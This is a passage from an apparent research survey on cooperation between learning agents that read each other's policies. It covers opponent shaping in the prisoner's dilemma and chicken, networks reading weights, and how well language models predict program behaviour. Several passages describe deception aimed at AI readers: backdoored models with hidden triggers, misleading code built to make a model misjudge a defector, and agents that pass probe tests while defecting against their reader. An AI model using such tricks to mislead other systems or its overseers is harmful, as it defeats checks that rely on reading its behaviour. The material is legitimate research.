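In another experiment, Hutter started the learners near a grounded fair bot. Cooperation between naive learners began to decay after a few hundred updates, in the way already described. LOLA learners with the same starting point were still cooperating after 1,000 updates, with s close to 1. Like the naive learners, they became more forgiving than a grounded fair bot, and this stopped chance defections from spreading through the chain of predictions. But d stayed low enough that defecting brought no advantage.

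### Choosing a learner

Suppose two principals, people or firms, each submit a learning agent to play on their behalf. The agents train against each other for 1,000 updates, and each principal receives its agent's payoff from one final round. The principals are then playing their own game, in which each chooses a learning rule. Hutter compared values of η from 1 to 30 for LOLA and SOS, with δ fixed at 1. He reports that counting payoffs from every round, not just the last, made no substantial difference.

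If both principals submit LOLA learners with η = 3, each gets 29.79. A principal that switches to 1, 10 or 30 while the other stays at 3 gets 29.55, 28.70 or 29.59, respectively. Both choosing η = 3 is therefore an equilibrium within this small menu, and it produces almost full cooperation. A principal also doesn't gain by giving its agent more foresight than its rival's. When an agent with η = 3 meets one with η = 1, the first gets 29.37 and the second gets 29.55. Two agents with η = 30 get only 23.89 each.

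The menu does not include a naive learner, but Foerster and colleagues compared naive learners with LOLA learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Against a naive opponent, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and another naive learner averaged −1.99. Against a LOLA opponent, a LOLA learner averaged −1.04 and a naive learner averaged −1.54, so a principal would do better with LOLA in both cases. They also tested a higher-order learner that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA learner, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA averaged.

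A principal might also submit a policy that doesn't learn, which Hutter's menu leaves out. For example, the policy could predict the opponent's action and copy it 40% of the time, and otherwise defect. With Hutter's payoffs, an opponent gets 10 if it always defects against this policy and 12 if it always cooperates. A naive learner would therefore move towards full cooperation, which would give the fixed policy 36, more than either principal gets when both submit learners that cooperate. However, two such fixed policies would defect against each other, and Hutter's experiments don't show how a LOLA learner would respond to one.

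### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Hutter treats swerving as cooperation. If both swerve, they get 30 each. If both go straight, they crash and get −30 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player who goes straight is to swerve.

Naive learners do fairly well in this game. One learns always to swerve and the other always to go straight, so their payoffs average 20. Small initial differences decide which learner does which. The open question is whether opponent-aware learners can get the 30 each that they would receive if both swerved.

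Their incentives favor the opposite. A's expected payoff is −30 + 30a + 70b − 40ab, and B's has the same form with a and b exchanged. B therefore gains from swerving more as long as A swerves less than three quarters of the time, and gains more the less A swerves. This means A can push B to swerve by going straight more often. In the prisoner's dilemma the shaping term rewards a learner for becoming responsive, but here it also rewards going straight regardless of what the other does.

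This table gives the row learner's average payoff in the final round, with LOLA learners on both sides.

| | Opponent's η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **η = 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **η = 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **η = 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

When a learner with η = 3 meets one with η = 1, it gets 33.0 and its opponent gets 9.8. But assuming that the opponent learns faster doesn't always help. A learner with η = 10 gets nothing against one with η = 1, which gets almost the full 40. A learner with η = 3 does best, or ties for best within the margin of error, against all four opponents. Both principals would therefore choose η = 3 and average 21.2, barely more than two naive learners get.

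SOS produced an even more lopsided result. An SOS learner with η = 1 averaged 0.00 against an opponent with η = 3, meaning that it swerved while the opponent, which had stopped predicting, went straight. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver can see that you won't turn and has to swerve. Transparency helps such a player because the other player can see that it won't respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to respond would gain it nothing, since the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect.

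When two LOLA learners had the same η, mutual swerving was the most likely outcome at some intermediate values. Pairs of SOS learners never did noticeably better than naive ones. Averages are a poor guide here because, relative to the naive average, each player loses 50 in a crash and gains only 10 when both swerve, so one crash cancels the gain from five runs of mutual swerving.

The crashes became a serious problem when Hutter switched from exact gradients to the three-term approximation. In the experiments described so far, his learners calculated exactly what their payoff would be after the opponent's anticipated step, whereas the original versions of LOLA and SOS estimate it by extending the current slope in a straight line. With the approximation and a large η, both learners kept going straight because each expected the other to swerve, and both got −30.

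In a calculation from a neutral start with η = 30, the straight-line approximation predicts that the opponent's next step will raise a learner's payoff by about 350, although no payoff in the game exceeds 40. The first update then lowers the parameter behind v by about 210. The S-shaped curve that turns parameters into probabilities is so flat there that later gradients would have almost no effect, which may be part of why the learners didn't recover.

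SOS was supposed to prevent this kind of arrogance, but its safeguard compares the shaping term with the LookAhead update instead of the naive gradient. When both players go straight, the naive gradient points towards swerving. The LookAhead update may not, because it already assumes that the opponent will swerve. In that case, the safeguard allows an update that leads to a crash.

Hutter also ran an iterated version of both games, in which learners remembered the previous round instead of predicting each other. They cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at similar values of η, roughly 1 to 10. In chicken they cooperated more often than in the one-shot game with prediction, over a wide range of η. A player with a memory can respond to its own last move as well as its opponent's, which allows strategies that mutual prediction doesn't.

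### A misreading, and the limits of the evidence

The main positive result of Hutter's study is that opponent-aware learners reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study as showing that transparent reinforcement learning agents "do not converge to cooperative equilibria", which is true only of the naive learners. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* more carefully calls it "challenging" for agents to learn cooperation under full transparency.

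Hutter's positive result may not extend to learners with less information than his had. His learners know the opponent's parameters, its payoffs and how its payoff changes with each parameter, and they calculate their gradients exactly instead of estimating them from play. Foerster and colleagues tested learners without some of this information, though in games without mutual prediction. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, their LOLA learners played tit for tat 81% of the time with exact gradients and 66% with gradients estimated from sampled games. Naive learners did so about 20% of the time.

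They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and each harms the other by picking up coins of the other's colour. A player who ignores colour would be expected to pick up its own about half the time. Learners with access to the opponent's parameters cooperated more, picking up their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from the opponent's moves.

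The larger gap is in prediction, because Hutter's formula supplies the exact result of every chain of mutual predictions. A learner only has to decide how often to predict and what to do with the answer, whereas a network that receives another network's raw parameters would first have to learn what they imply about behaviour. A policy here also consists of only four probabilities, so small adjustments can always reach one such as the grounded fair bot, and the shaping term points towards it from the start. The experiments show that the right learning rule can find conditional cooperation under these conditions, but they don't show whether it can do so in a space of programs where most changes produce nothing useful.

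### Later work on opponent-aware learning

Hutter's experiments appear to have no published replication. In the closest later study, by Todorov and colleagues, players respond to each other's parameters but follow the naive gradient. Research on opponent-aware learning has continued, mostly in iterated games where agents learn from past moves and don't read each other's policies.

Much of this research aims to do without LOLA's assumptions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes two approaches. In one, the learner treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a larger game and learns to play it. The other, Advantage Alignment, builds reciprocity into the update by adding a second consideration to the learner's usual estimate of how good an action is. If its past dealings with the other player have gone better than expected, the learner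 favours actions that are good for that player, and if worse, it favours actions that are bad for them. The method also works with more than two agents and when agents see only part of their surroundings.

Later experiments have continued to find exploitation as well as cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took the other side's learning into account cooperated with each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and extorted naive learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the approach to language models, and its results in the game of chicken resemble Hutter's. When two ordinary agents played, one ended up yielding to the other, and which one yielded varied from run to run. When one agent was trained to shape the other, it scored 0.99 on average and its opponent scored −0.99. Giving an agent a fuller record of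 play without the shaping method did not produce this effect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) returns to agents that can see each other's policies. It replaces Hutter's exact formula with language models that interpret the policies approximately, so the models have to work out what an opponent's policy will do, a problem that Hutter's set-up solved in advance. It improves the policies through "textual gradients", which are written feedback used in place of numerical gradients.

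## Neural networks that read an opponent's parameters

Each of Hutter's players needs only four numbers, but most learning agents are neural networks with thousands of weights or more. A network that conditions on its opponent would have to learn what those weights imply, and its designer first needs a way to feed them in. Listing them as inputs causes two problems.

### Too many numbers

A fully connected network with one hidden layer and a single output, such as the probability of cooperating, has more parameters than inputs, so it can't take all the parameters of a network of its own size as separate inputs. If it has n inputs and h hidden units, each hidden unit has n incoming weights, one outgoing weight and a bias, which is a constant added to the unit's input. The output also has a bias, so the network has (n + 2)h + 1 parameters, which is n + 3 even with only one hidden unit.

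Making the reader larger helps only until the other network has to read it in return. A network with 10 inputs and 64 hidden units has 769 parameters, and a reader with 769 inputs and 64 hidden units has 49,345. To read that reader, the first network needs 49,345 inputs, which gives it about 3.2 million parameters, and the reader is then too small again. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes this loop and calls it one of two "insurmountable obstacles" to networks that read each other.

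That claim is too strong, because the argument covers only networks with a separate input for each parameter. A recurrent network takes in one number at a time and applies the same weights at every step, so it can read more parameters than it has. A short program with a loop can read a text of any length for the same reason. However, the network must store whatever it needs from the list in a memory of fixed size.

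Another way around this problem is to let a large network read the parameters of a small one that doesn't read the large one's. This can't sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The small network won't respond to any change in the large one, so the large one earns more by defecting.

### Many lists for one behaviour

The hidden units of a network have no natural order. If two units swap places along with all their weights, the list of parameters changes but the network's behaviour doesn't. With 64 hidden units there are 64! orderings, or about 10⁸⁹. Many networks also use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the number of equivalent lists is infinite.

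This makes the exact-copy program even more fragile for networks than for source code. Two separately trained networks will almost never have matching weights, even if they learn the same policy. A reader that learns from examples can train on only a tiny fraction of the lists that represent any one policy, and it has to treat the rest the same way.

Sorting the hidden units, for example by their biases, would give each network a standard order. But when two biases cross, the units swap positions and the reader's input jumps although the opponent has hardly changed, and gradient learners handle such jumps badly.

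### Building the symmetry into the reader

A smoother method is to apply the same small function to each hidden unit's weights, add up the results and pass the total to the rest of the reader. The total doesn't depend on the order of the units, and the reader doesn't have to grow when the opponent has more of them. In a network with several layers, reordering one layer rearranges the weights on both sides of it, so the reader needs an equivariant architecture, which keeps track of which weights belong together.

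Two readers of this kind might still be unable to read each other. If the small function takes in all n + 2 numbers that belong to one hidden unit, each of its own hidden units has n + 2 incoming weights, a bias and at least one outgoing weight. That makes at least n + 4 numbers, which is more than the function can take in, so the size problem returns. The reader would have to share its parameters at the level of single weights rather than hidden units.

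Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, lists equivariant architectures and learned embeddings among the existing ways to analyse networks from their weights. An embedding is a short list of numbers that represents the full set of weights. One way to get it is to train a network to compress the weights and then reconstruct them. No published experiment appears to have built either method into an agent and trained that agent against another in a social dilemma.

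### Recording what a policy does

A network can also ignore the opponent's weights and use only its policy's outputs on a few test inputs. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to predict how well a policy will score. Its evaluator network receives only those outputs. The test inputs, called probing states, start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the evaluator's weights until the outputs are informative.

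They tested the evaluator on Cart Pole, a task where a cart must keep a pole balanced. They generated 1,000 random policies, measured each one over 100 episodes, and trained the evaluator only on policies that scored 30 or less out of 100. Then they adjusted the weights of new policies to raise the evaluator's predicted score. If the evaluator had learned something general about policies, the real scores would rise too.

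For policies without hidden units, both raw weights and probing states worked, and scores reached about 70. This is expected, since the two methods are mathematically equivalent for a linear policy. For policies with 30 hidden units, raw weights failed, but with 20 probing states, which gave the evaluator 40 numbers per policy, all five starting policies improved to near the maximum. The experiment doesn't show whether size or symmetry made raw weights fail, but these policies have only about 200 parameters, so symmetry was probably at least part of the cause.

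Networks can sometimes learn from raw weights. In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) gave policy parameters directly to their value functions and found new policies that beat every policy in the training data. Their tests included deep networks. This may have worked because successive versions of a single learner's policy keep their hidden units in the same order. If so, an agent might learn to read the weights of a long-term training partner but fail to read those of an unfamiliar agent that behaves the same way.

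Later work combined the two ideas. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022), a randomly initialised policy could learn optimal behaviour from knowing how to act in three learned states in Swimmer and five in Hopper, which are simulated swimming and hopping tasks. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) notes that a policy's recorded outputs stay the same under the symmetries of its weights and don't depend on its architecture.

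All four studies evaluate or improve policies that act alone, and none has an opponent. Moving the method to a program game is harder than it looks. A Cart Pole policy receives four numbers about a cart and a pole, but a policy in a program game receives the other player's policy, so the test inputs have to be policies as well. Three would be enough to tell apart the simple programs from earlier sections:

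| Program | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Always defect** | defects | defects | defects |
| **Conditional cooperator** | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Barasz and colleagues' suspicious variant** | defects | defects | cooperates |

(The last entry for the suspicious variant assumes that its proofs about the conditional cooperator succeed.)

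These answers reveal how the opponent will treat the reader only if it treats the reader like one of the three test policies. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* notes that a gradient passing through recorded outputs ignores any change in the weights that doesn't affect those outputs. This makes the problem worse when the opponent is also learning. Unlike a fixed Cart Pole policy, an opponent that trains against such a reader has an incentive to give good answers on the tests, whatever it does elsewhere. It could learn to cooperate with the three test policies and defect against the reader.

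### Simulating the opponent

The closest experiment to mutual reading in a social dilemma uses simulation. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained an agent against a second network, the "detective", whose objective is to earn as much as possible against whatever agent it meets. They used the Coin Game, where players can take each other's coins.

Before each move, the detective tests the agent's policy by simulating every move it could make itself. Each simulation covers the next four steps between the agent and an opponent that makes the chosen move and then plays at random. The detective runs each simulation 16 times and feeds the average results into its own network. If the agent retaliates when someone takes its coins, taking them leads to worse simulated results, and the detective can learn to leave them alone.

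The agent's gradient includes a term for how a change in its policy would change the detective's next move. This gives the agent credit for being responsive, as LOLA does. But LOLA accounts for only one learning step by the opponent, whereas the detective approximates an opponent that has finished learning how to respond.

The resulting agents cooperated conditionally. They scored 0.33 when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 0.34 for two players who always cooperate. Against an opponent that took every coin it could, they scored −0.11, whereas a player who always cooperates scored −0.31. A search algorithm looking for the most profitable way to play against them ended up cooperating fully. The same algorithm found a way to exploit agents trained with POLA, a refinement of LOLA. These results come from three training runs.

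However, part of the cooperation came from also training the agent against copies of itself. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this amounts to maximising the two players' combined payoff. Without this training, the Coin Game agents learned something like extortion and didn't cooperate with their own copies. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma that used a tree search instead of the detective, agents given this training learned tit for tat. Those without it learned a version that defects first, so two of them would defect throughout.

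The detective examines the agent, but the agent never examines the detective, which is discarded after training. The trained agent responds to past moves, which would be no use in a one-shot game. Letting both sides simulate each other brings back the endless loop from the first section. Aghajohari and colleagues left the match between two search players out of their results because each would have to simulate the other forever. Hutter's players avoid this by sometimes acting without a prediction, as the grounded fair bot does, but nobody appears to have trained full-size networks that simulate each other under such a rule.

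### Language models that read weights

Until recently, designers had to train a network specifically to interpret another network's weights. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, could often read a small network's weights as text and describe what the network does. Several groups tested the claim within weeks.

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) is the most relevant paper here because its networks play repeated two-player games. Each network has 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights, and its inputs are the opponent's last action and a signal that marks the first round. Crayton gave the weights to a mid-size open model from DeepSeek, which had no tools and could not run the network. One task was to predict the network's action after each of the 15 possible opponent histories of up to three rounds.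 The model got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. Random guessing would get all 15 right in about one reply in 33,000.

In a harder task, the model had to write out the network's rule as a list of states and transitions. In 62 of 66 replies, its rule matched the network on every opponent sequence up to length ten. Crayton also disguised some networks by reordering and rescaling their hidden units and adding spare ones. The model recovered the rule in all 18 replies about disguised versions of the six networks used for comparison, so the symmetry problem didn't stop a general-purpose model from reading networks of this size. A simple search that could only test the network's behaviour needed 256 tests to recover all eight of its target rules, though Crayton notes that better search methods exist.

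A player would also have to turn what it reads into a policy of its own. Given an English description of the possible opponents, the model found an optimal policy in all 20 replies when it could state the policy as a rule, but in only 13 of 20 when it had to write out every weight. It was much worse at repairs, fixing a network in 4 of 18 replies after Crayton changed one of the network's outputs by altering just two weights. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, likewise finds that models can write working control policies from scratch but lack the precision for small repairs.

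Results on larger networks are weaker. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the video game a network plays in 12 of 12 cases, and that both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. But much of this success came from the first layer, where the weights show which parts of the screen matter. On three games the researchers had invented, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

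Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but only sampled the middle, and it filled the gaps by assuming familiar datasets. It mistook a network that classifies satellite photos with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals. When Ahmed changed the order of a network's output labels, the model still found which outputs belonged together but gave all of them the wrong names. These are mostly single runs, and image classifiers don't play games, but a model that reads an opponent's parameters shouldn't assume that the opponent's policy is a familiar one.

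In a test more directly relevant to trust, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models, some of which had been trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. A conditional cooperator needs that information, because an opponent could cooperate with almost everyone and defect only against the agent reading its weights.

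None of these studies trained agents against each other. Crayton's networks play repeated games, but they are fixed and respond only to past moves, not to an opponent's weights.

### Avoiding weights altogether

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, agents see a single number that measures how similar their policies are, and they can learn to cooperate using simple training methods. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without training them. Six of the models always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%.

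*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* replaces the weights with source code, which is shorter and which language models can already read. A language model updates the agents' programs in turn. It reads one agent's code, which stays fixed, and writes a program for the other agent in response, then revises that program using the scores and error messages from test runs. The model reads the opponent's code between games, and the finished programs don't receive it as input, so they are not conditional cooperators in the sense of a program game.

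The tasks weren't social dilemmas either. In three small matrix games, both players always received the same payoff, and the agents quickly found the best outcome. In the fourth task, two agents had to collect food together on a grid, and average performance was unstable and fell towards the end. The procedure then returned the pair of programs that had achieved the highest combined reward. These results show that a language model can write code that fits a partner's code when the two agents have the same goal, but they don't show whether either agent would exploit the other if it could gain by doing so.

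### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to show full-size networks learning conditional cooperation by reading each other's raw weights. Making networks better at reading weights would remove only one obstacle, because two naive learners could understand each other perfectly and still learn to defect.

Such an experiment would also need controls to show that any cooperation came from reading the opponent's parameters. Cooperation should break down if the experimenters shuffle the weights given to each network while leaving the real opponent unchanged. Reordering only the opponent's hidden units does not change its policy, so cooperation should then continue. Agents that fail this second test would have learned to recognise a familiar list of numbers, much like the exact-copy program, and would defect against an unfamiliar opponent with the same policy.

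## How well language models predict what a program will do

A language model that reads an opponent's source code can mispredict what the opponent will do. By contrast, Hutter's players get exact predictions from a formula, and a proof-searching program never acts on a false prediction. Whether a language model can support conditional cooperation depends on how often it misjudges opponents and whether they can deliberately mislead it.

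### A benchmark of prisoner's dilemma strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a benchmark called SPARC from 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies come from Axelrod, a public Python library for research on that game, and average 76 lines of code. A model reads one strategy and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the right answers by running each strategy against such an opponent.

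Names and comments can reveal what a program will do, so the study used three versions of the code, all with the same logic. The unmasked version keeps the original names. The masked version removes comments and replaces class names, which in this library are the strategy names, with uninformative labels. The obfuscated version also replaces function, variable and parameter names with meaningless strings, although traces of the strategy's name remained in about 2% of programs.

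The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models. The reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, work through a problem before answering. The others either answered immediately or were told to think step by step.

| Model | Unmasked | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, step by step** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
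| **DeepSeek-V3, immediate** | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| **Qwen 2.5 Coder, step by step** | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 Coder, immediate** | 68.5 | 66.4 | 49.8 |
| **Mistral Small, step by step** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, immediate** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped every model tested both with and without it, and nearly doubled Mistral Small's score on unmasked code. Small differences between the top models mean little, because one program is worth 0.4 points and o4-mini beat DeepSeek-V3 on masked code by a single program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say that obfuscation had only a minor effect. This is true of o4-mini, which got about nine fewer programs right (roughly 4 points) on obfuscated code than on masked code. But Qwen 2.5 Coder's score fell by 17 points between the same two versions when it had to answer immediately.

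The models did significantly worse on the 85 strategies that make random choices. The way the question was posed may partly explain this. A strategy that cooperates with probability 95% in each round will cooperate for all ten rounds about 60% of the time. If the right answer comes from a single run, even a perfect reader of the code will get this strategy wrong about 40% of the time. A fairer test would ask for the probability. Some weakness on random programs would matter here, because the grounded fair bot makes random choices.

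### What an accuracy of 88% means

A model that always answers "yes" would score the share of strategies that always cooperate in the test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report this share in the main text or in the appendix that describes the strategies, so there is no baseline for judging the scores. Tit for tat and many of its relatives never defect first, so the share could be well above half. If it is 60%, o4-mini's 88% closes 70% of the gap between a constant "yes" and a perfect score, but if it is 80%, only 40%. Mistral Small's 40.2% is also hard to interpret without the share. It is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but a model could get it without misreading anything if it gave the less common answer to nearly every question.

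Even a perfect score would show only part of what a conditional cooperator needs, because the only opponent in the test always cooperates. Against that opponent, tit for tat looks the same as a program that cooperates regardless of its opponent, or one that cooperates only with unconditional cooperators. A player who relied on the SPARC question would also wrongly reject the suspicious program of Barasz and colleagues, which exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with suitable conditional ones. Since the test opponent doesn't read anything, the model never has to predict a program that is also predicting the model.

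The Axelrod library may also have been in the models' training data. Obfuscation removes the names, but a well-known algorithm can still be recognisable from its structure. Newly written strategies would better test whether models predict a program's behaviour by analysing its code or by relying on memorised examples.

### How much accuracy cooperation needs

Suppose two conditional cooperators use language models to judge each other. Each independently recognises the other as a cooperator 88% of the time and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both cooperate in 77.4% of games, one exploits the other in 21.1%, and both defect in 1.4%. Each averages about 2.87, only slightly less than the 3 they would get with perfect recognition.

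Suppose one player now switches to a program that always defects. If the other player's model misclassifies it as a cooperator with probability f, the defector gets 5 with probability f and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4f. This is more than 2.87 only if f exceeds about 0.47.

More generally, if the cooperators recognise each other with probability p, each earns 1 + 3p − p², and defecting pays when f exceeds p(3 − p)/4:

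| Cooperators recognise each other | Each earns | Defecting pays if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| **88%** | 2.87 | 0.47 |
| **75%** | 2.69 | 0.42 |
| **50%** | 2.25 | 0.31 |

These thresholds are fairly high. If both players use the same model, their errors might coincide, but that would lower the threshold at 88% only to 0.44. SPARC doesn't report how often models mistake defectors for cooperators, but their overall accuracy limits how high that rate could be. If o4-mini got 12% of all programs wrong and every error was of this kind, f could exceed 0.47 only if fewer than about 26% of the strategies ever defected in the test. Ordinary errors therefore probably wouldn't make outright defection advantageous, provided that models judge opponents in a real program game about as well as they judge these strategies.

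A program that cheats only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose one player in the same pair at 88% changes its program to defect ten percentage points more often. That player gains unless the other player's chance of cooperating falls by about six points in response. Noticing such a small difference in behaviour requires a much more precise reader than recognising a constant defector does, and SPARC suggests that hidden randomness is the kind of behaviour models read worst. In the extreme case, where both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the base game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

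Imperfect prediction also brings back the drift towards unconditional cooperation, because simpler code is easier to read. Against a conditional cooperator, "always cooperate" earns on average three times the probability that the opponent recognises it. If that probability is above about 95.5%, which is plausible for a one-line program, a player earns more by dropping the condition than the 2.87 from keeping it.

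The 88% in the example also leaves out mutual prediction. If two grounded fair bots with ε = 0.05 misread the result 12% of the time at each step in a chain of predictions, the formula for Hutter's players gives an overall cooperation rate of about 59%. A model that could correctly predict the outcome of the whole chain without working through each step would avoid this drop in cooperation, but SPARC doesn't test whether models can do that.

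### Code that misleads its reader

The relevant value of f is for the most deceptive program an opponent can find, not the average defector, because an opponent with access to the same language model can test many programs on it and submit the one that works best. Experiments on misleading code give some idea of how effective this could be.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (*CodeCrash*, 2025) altered short Python programs without affecting their results and tested how well 17 models predicted the output. When models had to answer immediately, accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points with misleading comments, 13.3 with misleading print statements, and 11.1 with comments giving a plausible but false hint about the result. Some models' accuracy fell much more on the 479 questions taken from human solutions to programming problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 66.0% to 31.7% with misleading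 comments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 73.8% to 41.8% with false hints.

Those models date from 2024, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses. Reasoning models resisted most of the changes but used two to three times as many tokens. One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 redundant tokens in response to a false hint. An opponent could use false hints to exhaust a reader's limited time. A reader that defects when its time runs out would lose cooperation but would not be open to exploitation.

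A deceiver benefits from a wrong prediction only if the error favours it, as when a model mistakes a defector for a cooperator. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, provide evidence that names can steer a model towards a particular error. They took the names from one program and put them into an unrelated one, leaving its behaviour unchanged. Models asked about the altered program often described what the borrowed names suggested. Changes to the prompt and additional training didn't remove the effect. The same method could give a defector the variable names of a cooperator. SPARC removes names but never supplies false ones, so its results don't show that models would resist this. Shen and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini, on tasks such as summarising code instead of predicting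 its output.

A careful reader can delete comments and rename variables before passing the code to a model, but tricks in the code itself remain. In one known example, the first line swaps the meanings of two built-in Python functions, *print* and *len*, so later code has to use *len* to print something. Models then choose between a version that uses the swapped names correctly and one that looks normal but is wrong, so guessing would score 50%. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) report that GPT-4o mini chose correctly only 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%. Step-by-step reasoning raised these scores to 1.90% and 14.35%. A program could similarly swap the names for "cooperate" and "defect" in its first line, and a reader that made the same mistake would have an f far above 0.47. However, both models are small,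 and stronger ones may not make this mistake.

Miceli Barone and colleagues also trained one model to fool another. A generator receives a program and writes a variant that behaves differently on at least one input, which it must name. An evaluator then sees both programs and must find an input on which they differ. GPT-4o mini was used for both. After seven rounds of training the generator, the untrained evaluator still succeeded on 76.0% of variants of the programs used in training and 88.4% of variants of new programs. One round of training the evaluator raised these rates to 87.0% and 91.7%.

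Failure rates of 12% to 24% are well below 0.47, but the evaluator had an easier task than a player in a program game, because the programs were known to differ and it only had to find where. The generator was also still improving when its training stopped. No published study appears to measure how often a current model mistakes a defector for a cooperator when the code is designed to deceive it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write misleading programs, but measured payoffs rather than how often a reader misjudged the code.

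### Current models and longer programs

Newer models are much better at predicting what a program will do, but only if they reason first. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs. Without running code, the models had to give the exact output for one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer run, and the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. These tasks offer almost no chance of a lucky guess, unlike yes-or-no questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

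| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning** | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

In one case, the short run goes through a loop five times and the long run 1,002 times. On average, accuracy was about 16 points lower on the longer run than on the shorter one. Chen and colleagues warn that length isn't the only difference, since a longer input can also make the program take different branches and produce a more complicated answer. One routine from a network-analysis library was hard at any length. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of the routine's 120 tasks, and none of the other settings solved any.

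A ten-round strategy resembles the shorter runs more than the longer ones, so a current reasoning model would probably score higher on it than o4-mini did on SPARC. Programs that simulate their opponents can run for much longer. A grounded fair bot may be only a few lines long, but if it makes twenty nested calls on average, a model that traces each call has many steps to get right.

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found two further problems in eight leading models. The models' accuracy varied considerably between programs that do the same thing in different ways, and they sometimes gave the right output after getting the intermediate steps wrong. A conditional cooperator with the first problem might cooperate with one version of a program and defect against an equivalent one. Because of the second, a model that correctly predicts a program's final actions may not understand the rule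 behind them, which it would need to predict the program's behaviour against a new opponent.

A player that is allowed to run code doesn't need these predictions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers to the SPARC questions by running the programs for ten rounds, and a player could do the same for any program that doesn't randomise. This works less well if the opponent can tell a test from the real game, or if it runs the player's program in return.

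### Recognising an equivalent program

The exact-copy program defects against a copy of itself with one extra space. A language model might fix this by judging whether two programs always behave the same way, even if their texts differ. This is harder than predicting one output because the answer has to hold for every possible input, and no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every pair of programs.

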